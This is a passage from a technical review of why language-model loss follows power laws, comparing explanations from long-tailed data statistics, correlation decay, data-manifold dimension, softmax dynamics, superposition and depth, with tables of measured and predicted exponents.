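In *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis*, Łukasz Dębowski links this to the long tail of rare items. If frequencies follow a Zipf-like law a little steeper than 1/k, new items keep appearing as a text goes on, at a slowly falling rate (Heaps' law). If each item also carries a fact that a reader cannot work out from the others, only its first appearance is a surprise, so the rate of surprise falls as Hilberg proposed. A tail of rare items can thus produce the gradual gain from longer contexts, which connects the two kinds of tail that premise 1 combines. This connection depends on a strong assumption about facts, which Dębowski presents as an abstraction, not a literal model of language.

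Dębowski finally shows that Hilberg's hypothesis limits how fast any model can improve. The data exponent can be at most 1 − θ and the model-size exponent at most (1 − θ)/θ. These are the formulas a/(1+a) and a from the theory of discrete patterns, with θ = 1/(1+a), but here they are upper limits instead of predictions. At θ = 0.8, the limits are 0.2 and 0.25. The published model-size exponents are about 0.34, which is above the second limit, so they would require θ to be about 0.75 or lower. Dębowski also warns that parameter count is an imperfect measure of the information a model holds.

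### Predicting the data exponent from text

Cagnetta and colleagues combined correlation decay with the gain from longer contexts to predict the data exponent itself. They began with pairs of tokens n places apart. For every pair of vocabulary items μ and ν, they compared how often the two occur at that distance with how often they would if they were independent:

C(n) = P(μ, then ν after n places) − P(μ) × P(ν)

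These differences form a large matrix. Its largest singular value measures the strongest correlation at distance n and falls roughly as n^-β.

A model has to learn these correlations from a finite sample. With D training tokens, the random error in an estimated frequency is about D^-1/2, as in an opinion poll. A correlation at distance n stands out only if n^-β is larger than that error, apart from constants. Solving for n gives the longest context from which the model can benefit:

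n* ∝ D^(1/(2β))

The last ingredient is the uncertainty about the next token for an ideal predictor that sees the previous n tokens. It falls towards the irreducible loss as n^-γ, which is Hilberg's hypothesis again, with γ = 1 − θ. A model that can use only n* tokens still has an excess loss of about (n*)^-γ, so

excess loss ∝ D^(-γ/(2β))

The data exponent is therefore γ/(2β). This assumes that a model quickly learns to use the context within its reach well, so that the main obstacle is always extending that reach. If learning within that reach is slower, its rate sets the exponent instead, as Cagnetta and colleagues expect in shallow networks, for example.

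They tested the formula on TinyStories, which contains simple stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and on WikiText, which contains Wikipedia articles. They trained networks on increasingly large portions of each, mostly with about 98 million parameters, so that the shortage of data would limit the loss. In the table, the ± values are standard errors, the ranges for the fitted exponents are 95 percent confidence intervals, and the last two rows follow from the formulas.

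| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation decay, β | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Gain from context, γ | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| Predicted data exponent | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Fitted exponent, first 5 points | 0.177 to 0.195 | 0.132 to 0.155 |
| Fitted exponent, longest range | 0.149 to 0.175 | 0.147 to 0.161 |
| Usable context with ten times the data | 3.7 times longer | 3.4 times longer |
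| Excess loss left with ten times the data | 65% | 72% |

The agreement is good, and the formula has no adjustable constants that could improve it. On TinyStories, the fitted exponent falls as the range grows to 12 points, until its interval barely overlaps the prediction. Cagnetta and colleagues expect such a departure once the usable context approaches the network's maximum context length.

In a second test, Cagnetta and colleagues measured a separate learning curve for each context length n, starting from 1 token. These curves differ widely because longer contexts need more data before they help. According to the theory, dividing the amount of data by n^(2β) and multiplying the loss by n^γ should put them all on one curve, and it very nearly did. For most of the networks, the match became visibly worse when β moved outside its measured range. The exception was a LLaMA-style network trained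 on TinyStories, whose curves lined up best with β between 0.6 and 0.7. A β of 0.65 would imply a data exponent of 0.25, yet that network's loss still fell at a rate compatible with 0.185. Cagnetta and colleagues did not explain the discrepancy.

They also checked the assumption of fast learning. For contexts of up to 12 tokens, they followed each curve after the correlations at that distance had become detectable. The remaining loss fell faster than the overall loss, as the theory requires.

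### How far the prediction reaches

The inputs, though described as statistics of language, depend partly on neural networks. Nobody can measure γ by counting, since almost every long context occurs only once, so Cagnetta and colleagues estimated it from the losses of their best-trained networks at different context lengths. Several architectures gave similar values, which supports treating γ as a property of the text, but for WikiText the central estimate rests on only three context lengths. The team also fitted the loss without first subtracting an irreducible loss, so these data exponents are not directly comparable with fits to the excess loss. The size of the exponents is also disputed.

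The greatest limitation of these experiments is that the usable context reached only a few tens of tokens, enough for syntax and a few sentences but far short of the themes and ideas further along Amodei's list. On WikiText, the correlations follow one power law up to about 32 tokens and a different one beyond, and the analysis used only the first. Current models train on trillions of tokens and accept contexts of more than 100,000 tokens. If the TinyStories exponents held that far, extending the usable context from 30 tokens to 100,000 would take about 1.6 million times as much data. The limit might also not apply to every network. In a simple artificial language, convolutional networks, which apply the same operation at every position, learned from less data than the theory requires.

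The theory also gives no exponent for model size, although Amodei's account was mainly about why larger networks do better. It predicts only how more data helps a network that is already large enough.

### Is text 1/f noise?

The measured correlations allow a direct check of the analogy. Wolfram Science notes that a 1/f^α spectrum corresponds to correlations that change as t^(α−1), so correlations that decay as n^-β, with β below 1, have α = 1 − β. This gives α = 0.12 for TinyStories and 0.06 for WikiText, where the error is wide enough to include zero. With α = 0.12, power rises by only about a third for each tenfold drop in frequency, compared with tenfold in 1/f noise. By this measure, and over these distances, text has power-law correlations but a nearly flat spectrum, well outside the range that researchers accept as 1/f noise. A feature of text that changes more slowly, such as its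 topic, could still have a steeper spectrum over longer distances.

In true 1/f noise, α is 1 and the correlations hardly fade. Text like that would not scale as Cagnetta and colleagues describe. With β = 0.1, ten times the data would make the usable context 100,000 times longer, so distant correlations would become detectable almost at once. The loss would then depend on how fast a network learns to use them. The measured exponents are accounted for by context that lengthens gradually, which requires correlations that fade much faster than in 1/f noise.

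## Explanations that do not need a long tail of patterns

The theories described so far derive the power law in the loss from a power law in the data, either in the frequencies of patterns or in the decay of correlations. Other theories derive it from the geometry of the data, or from how networks store and learn things. If one of these is right about language models, text could have a long tail that has little to do with why the loss falls so smoothly.

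### The dimension of the data

*A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) is the source of the alternative explanation that Amodei mentioned to Patel in 2023. Sharma and Kaplan suppose that a network represents each input as a point on a d-dimensional surface, the data manifold, where nearby points require similar predictions. A larger network can divide this surface into smaller regions and fit each region separately.

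If the surface is a d-dimensional cube and N parameters are enough for N regions, each region has sides of length s = N^(-1/d). Many networks fit a straight-line function within each region, and a smooth curve departs from a straight line by an amount proportional to s². The squared error is the square of this departure. The excess cross-entropy loss behaves the same way when the errors are small, so

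excess loss ∝ s⁴ = N^(-4/d)

With d = 12, for example, halving s takes 4,096 times as many parameters and cuts the excess loss by a factor of 16, which gives an exponent of 1/3. The argument does not require some patterns to be rarer than others, and it also suggests why one power law could cover such a wide range of sizes. In 12 dimensions, a thousandfold increase in parameters makes the regions less than twice as fine, so the change in scale is unlikely to expose new structure in the data.

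Sharma and Kaplan tested the formula by training networks to imitate randomly generated networks with 2 to 19 inputs. They estimated d separately, from the distances between neighbouring points in the trained networks' last layer, and found that the exponent was close to 4/d. When they penalised the error raised to a power p instead of its square, the exponent changed to about 2p/d, as the theory predicts.

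The match is poor for language. The model-size exponent of 0.076 from the 2020 scaling study would require about 53 dimensions, but Sharma and Kaplan measured more than 90 in a 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2. They regard 4/d as a lower limit on the exponent, since a function with a simple structure can be easier to learn, and 0.076 is above the limit their measurement implies. The newer exponents of about 0.34 widen the gap, because they correspond to only 12 dimensions. It is also doubtful that text has a single value of d, since points from one passage of 1,024 tokens gave about 7.

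Bahri, Dyer and colleagues showed in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021, published in PNAS in 2024) that this geometry also produces a kind of tail. They studied linear models, which approximate very wide networks, and split the variation in the data into components ranked by size. When the data lie on a smooth surface, the largest components are broad features and the smaller ones are finer details. The size of component k falls as k^-(1+a), where a is inversely proportional to d, and the excess loss falls as a power of model size with exponent a. This is the same sum over a tail as in the theory of discrete patterns, so Kaplan's explanation is closer to Amodei's than it sounds. But the components far down the list are fine details that may be present in every example, whereas a rare pattern is absent from most examples.

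Bahri and colleagues also separated two kinds of scaling. In variance-limited scaling, data are plentiful for the size of the network, and the remaining effect of limited data is random error, whose variance falls as 1/D for almost any dataset. In resolution-limited scaling, data are the bottleneck, and the exponent depends on the dataset and is usually below 1. The same distinction applies to network size. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) stresses that the two kinds occur together, with resolution-limited scaling in the scarce resource and variance-limited scaling in the plentiful one. The small exponents of language models therefore need a special explanation, while an exponent of 1 does not.

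### A random walk without power laws

The most direct test of whether scaling laws require a power law in the data is to use data without one. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) does this with random walks on a graph of 8,192 nodes joined by about 53,000 randomly placed edges. Each step moves to one of the current node's neighbours, all equally likely, and the sequence of visited nodes serves as a text, with each node as a token. A typical node has about 13 neighbours, no node is much more common than the others, and correlations along the walk decay exponentially.

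Barkeshli and colleagues trained two-layer transformers, small versions of the networks behind language models, to predict the next node. The excess loss still fell roughly as a power law, with an average exponent of 1.03 for model size and 0.75 for data. (In the paper's notation, α_D is the model-size exponent at a fixed data size, and β_N is the data exponent at a fixed model size.) They compared each power-law fit with the best-fitting exponential that levels off at a constant. The exponential's squared error was about 7 times larger for model size and 24 times larger for data. This rules out an exponential, but many other curves could resemble a power law over this range.

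Adding a power law to the data changed little. On a graph where a few nodes have very many neighbours and most have few, the exponents were 0.82 and 0.74. So the loss can follow a power law even when the data does not.

The result for data is less surprising than it looks, because simple counting also produces a power law. To predict the next node, a learner can record how often each neighbour has followed the current node. After D observations, the estimate of a probability p has a variance of p(1 − p)/D. The excess loss is approximately the sum of each squared error divided by 2p, so for a table with V possible outcomes,

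average excess loss ≈ Σ (1 − p) / 2D = (V − 1) / 2D

For the whole graph, the same calculation gives about 49,000/D. Hutter's learner improves exponentially when all patterns are equally common, because it can memorise a fixed label from a single example. Estimating a probability instead requires averaging over many examples, which reduces the error only gradually. Barkeshli and colleagues derived this 1/D law as a baseline. Their transformers improved more slowly than counting would, and the baseline explains neither the exponent of 0.75 nor the power law in model size.

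The exponents also varied with the graph. With 1,000 nodes they were 0.67 for model size and 0.68 for data, and with 50,000 nodes and two million edges they were 2.4 and 1.4. The data therefore affect the exponent even when they contain no power law. This is consistent with a weaker form of Amodei's idea, in which the statistics of language determine how fast the loss falls but do not cause it to follow a power law.

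### From word pairs to natural language

Barkeshli and colleagues then moved towards real text in four stages. The simplest text came from a bigram model based on the frequencies of word pairs in educational web pages. The next two came from one-layer and two-layer transformers trained on the same pages, and the last was the pages themselves. The table gives the results for two-layer transformers trained on each text with the same settings.

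| Training text | Estimated irreducible loss | Model-size exponent | Data exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word pairs | 5.40 | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| From a one-layer transformer | 4.04 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| From a two-layer transformer | 3.81 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Natural language | 3.18 | 0.50 | 0.41 |

As the text becomes richer, the model-size exponent falls by half while the data exponent stays fairly close to 0.5. Nearly all of the fall comes at the first step, when the text begins to depend on more than the previous token. The last step, to natural language, does not change the model-size exponent. Structure beyond word pairs therefore seems to make performance improve more slowly as the network grows, which fits the idea that language contains much that is hard to learn. But the series does not isolate the effect of a long tail, because word-pair frequencies already roughly follow a power law.

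The exponents also depended on the training settings. For natural language, they were 0.35 and 0.51 with a more conventional scheme for setting initial weights and learning rates, larger batches and longer contexts. The text was the same, so a theory based only on the statistics of language cannot explain the difference.

### Peaked predictions and training time

Yizhou Liu, Jeff Gore and their colleagues at MIT go further and argue that the architecture fixes the exponents. *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts from softmax, the function that turns a model's raw score for each token into a probability proportional to e raised to that score. The next token in a text is often fairly predictable, so the correct distribution is peaked, with most of the probability on a few tokens. To produce such a distribution, a model needs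 scores that are far apart. Let β be their spread, and suppose the model already ranks the tokens correctly and only has to raise β towards a much larger target.

The remaining loss is then proportional to 1/β. A follow-up by Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore (2026), *Emergent One-third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate*, gives an intuitive reason. Once β is large, the model's errors are mainly near ties, where the two best candidates have almost equal scores. If small gaps of every size are about equally common, doubling β roughly halves the number of near ties, because it doubles every gap between scores.

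Training changes β at a rate proportional to the slope of the loss. Since the loss is proportional to 1/β, its slope is proportional to 1/β², and

dβ/dt ∝ 1/β², so β³ ∝ t and excess loss ∝ t^(-1/3)

Eight times as much training, measured by the sum t of the learning rates over all steps, doubles β and halves this part of the loss. Language models usually see each token only once, so t grows roughly in proportion to the amount of data, and the data exponent should also be about 1/3. The law holds only while β is large but still far from its target. If the correct distribution is flat, the loss falls much faster, almost exponentially.

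Liu and colleagues confirmed the exponent in a one-layer model and then examined the Pythia models at successive points in training. After they subtracted a fitted constant for each model, the losses of models of different sizes fell on nearly the same curve, with exponents close to 1/3. Contrary to the derivation, however, the spread of the output scores grew at about the predicted rate early on and then stopped growing, while the loss kept falling at the same rate. The follow-up suggests that the bottleneck may instead be in attention, which also uses softmax, to decide how much weight to give each earlier token. In some of Pythia's attention heads, the spread was still growing at about the predicted rate late in training. A softmax anywhere in the network can produce the same exponent, so we cannot tell from the exponent alone which one is responsible.

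This mechanism is also relevant to the learning times that Wang and colleagues measured. If a near tie resolves when β becomes large enough for its gap, then ties with smaller gaps resolve later, and the number still unresolved falls as t^(-1/3). This produces a heavy tail of learning times without any rare patterns. The mechanism alone does not explain why models learned rare tokens, and tokens that need long contexts, later than others.

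### Crowded representations

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) proposes a different mechanism for scaling with model size. A network represents each token as a list of m numbers, where m is the network's width. A network with a width of a few thousand has to represent more than 50,000 tokens and many more concepts. Networks do this through superposition, assigning each feature a direction in m-dimensional space and letting the directions overlap.

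The team studied a small model trained to compress a list of features into m numbers and then recover the list. They controlled the amount of superposition by adjusting a term that shrinks or enlarges the weights during training. With little superposition, the model represents each of the m most common features in its own direction and drops the rest. The loss is then the total frequency of the dropped features, as in Amodei's explanation but with width in place of the number of patterns.

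With strong superposition, the model represents every feature, and the loss comes from interference. The squares of the m components of a direction of length 1 add up to 1, so its squared overlap with a typical other direction is about 1/m. Squared error depends on the squared overlap, so

excess loss ∝ 1/m

Doubling the width halves the interference whether the frequencies follow a power law, an exponential or a straight line, unless they are very unequal. For frequencies proportional to k^-α, the exponent for width was about 1 until α reached 1.5, and then rose as 2(α − 1).

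Token frequencies have α close to 1, well within the range where the loss falls as 1/m. This removes an obstacle to explanations based on single words, which is that frequencies of 1/k are too flat to give a power law if a network learns tokens one after another. Strong superposition also contradicts premise 3 of Amodei's argument, because a small network already represents the rare features, and a larger one reduces the interference among all features.

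Liu and colleagues compared this prediction with four public families of language models, from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The squared overlaps in the output layer fell roughly as 1/m, and the excess loss fell as a power of width with an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04. They also converted the model-size exponent of 0.35 from Chinchilla, a set of training runs that Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind reported in 2022, into a width exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06. Both width exponents are close to 1 but about two standard errors below it. The 2026 review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* cautions that the measurements support an interpretation of the output layer but do not identify what drives the loss in the rest of the network.

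Wider language models are usually also deeper, so width alone cannot explain their lower loss. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026), from the same group, reports that the loss falls roughly as 1/depth. Most layers make similar small corrections, and averaging their errors reduces the total error, as averaging repeated measurements does. The paper rejects the idea that each added layer handles a new level of abstraction, but it cannot exclude other mechanisms that would give the same exponent. It also leaves open why the layers are so similar, a question that *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention* (2026) tries to answer.

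Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, combine the three mechanisms. The parameter count is roughly proportional to the width squared times the depth. If width and depth grow together, both are proportional to N^(1/3), so the model-size exponent is also 1/3:

excess loss ≈ A / N^(1/3) + B / D^(1/3)

In this proposal, the data and the details of the architecture affect A and B but not the exponents. When Liu and Gore let the exponents vary in a fit to 235 Chinchilla runs, they got 0.87 ± 0.06 for width, 0.97 ± 0.20 for depth and 0.34 ± 0.01 for data. For another model family, Farseer, they got 0.30 ± 0.01 for model size and 0.35 ± 0.01 for data. These values are near the predictions, but the test is not entirely neutral. Liu and Gore left out 10 Chinchilla runs and 80 of the 404 Farseer runs as insufficiently trained, and they chose those numbers by minimising the uncertainty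 of a fit whose exponents were already fixed at the predicted values.

### Which data exponent is right?

These theories predict different values for the data exponent, so measuring it should distinguish between them, but published values depend heavily on how researchers fit their curves. The formula of Cagnetta and colleagues gives 0.14 to 0.19 and the softmax mechanism gives 1/3, while Barkeshli and colleagues usually measured about 0.5 on natural language.

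| Measurement or prediction | Data exponent |
|---|---|
| 2020 scaling study, fitted to the total loss | 0.095 |
| Predicted from WikiText and TinyStories | 0.14 and 0.19 |
| Chinchilla, original fit | 0.28 |
| Softmax mechanism | 0.33 |
| Chinchilla, 235 runs fitted with width and depth | 0.34 |
| Chinchilla, later refit of the original formula | 0.37 |
| Chinchilla, separate fit for each model size | 0.41 |
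| Small transformers on web text, several set-ups | 0.36 to 0.55 |

The four Chinchilla values come from essentially the same experiments. Barkeshli and colleagues obtained the highest value by letting the exponent differ between model sizes, which gave a range from about 0.3 to 0.6. They found that this fit the data much better than the usual formula with one exponent for all sizes, although it has many more adjustable constants. They also found that their exponents shifted with the range of points included. Agreement to within 0.05 is therefore weak evidence for any theory.

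The largest distortion comes from leaving out the irreducible loss. If the excess loss falls with exponent b, the total loss at any point falls with a smaller exponent:

apparent exponent = b × (excess loss / total loss)

Leaving the irreducible loss out of a fit makes the exponent look smaller. With an irreducible loss of 1.7 nats and an excess loss of 0.68 nats, a true exponent of 1/3 looks like 0.095, the value in the 2020 study. Barkeshli and colleagues found that including the irreducible loss nearly doubled the model-size exponent that Michaud and colleagues had obtained from Pythia, which would raise it from 0.083 to about 0.16.

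The same correction might reconcile the results of Cagnetta and colleagues with the softmax mechanism, but it would apply to their prediction as well as their measurement. Their theory subtracts the irreducible loss, but their fits do not, either for the learning curves or for γ, the gain from context. Both numbers are therefore probably too low, and by similar factors if the two fits cover similar losses, so they could still agree after the correction. For them to reach 1/3, the excess over the irreducible loss would have to make up about 56 percent of the total loss on TinyStories and 42 percent on WikiText. Checking this would take a reliable estimate of the irreducible loss for each dataset.

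Liu and Gore suggest that the theories describe different stages of training. Early in training, a model's predictions are fairly flat, softmax is nearly linear, and the statistics of the data determine the exponent. Later, the predictions become peaked and the exponent settles at 1/3. They report that the range of 0.14 to 0.19 agrees with the early stage. But Cagnetta and colleagues did not stop training their networks early, and the amount of data, rather than the training time, limited the loss.

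Researchers could test the two explanations more clearly by training for longer on repeated text from a fixed dataset. The softmax mechanism concerns the number of training steps, while the theory of Cagnetta and colleagues concerns the number of distinct tokens, and in ordinary training the two increase together. Under the softmax mechanism, the loss could keep falling as the text repeats, as Liu and Gore expect when the data are diverse enough. If the limit is the distance at which a model can detect correlations, repetition would soon stop helping, because it adds no new evidence about them.
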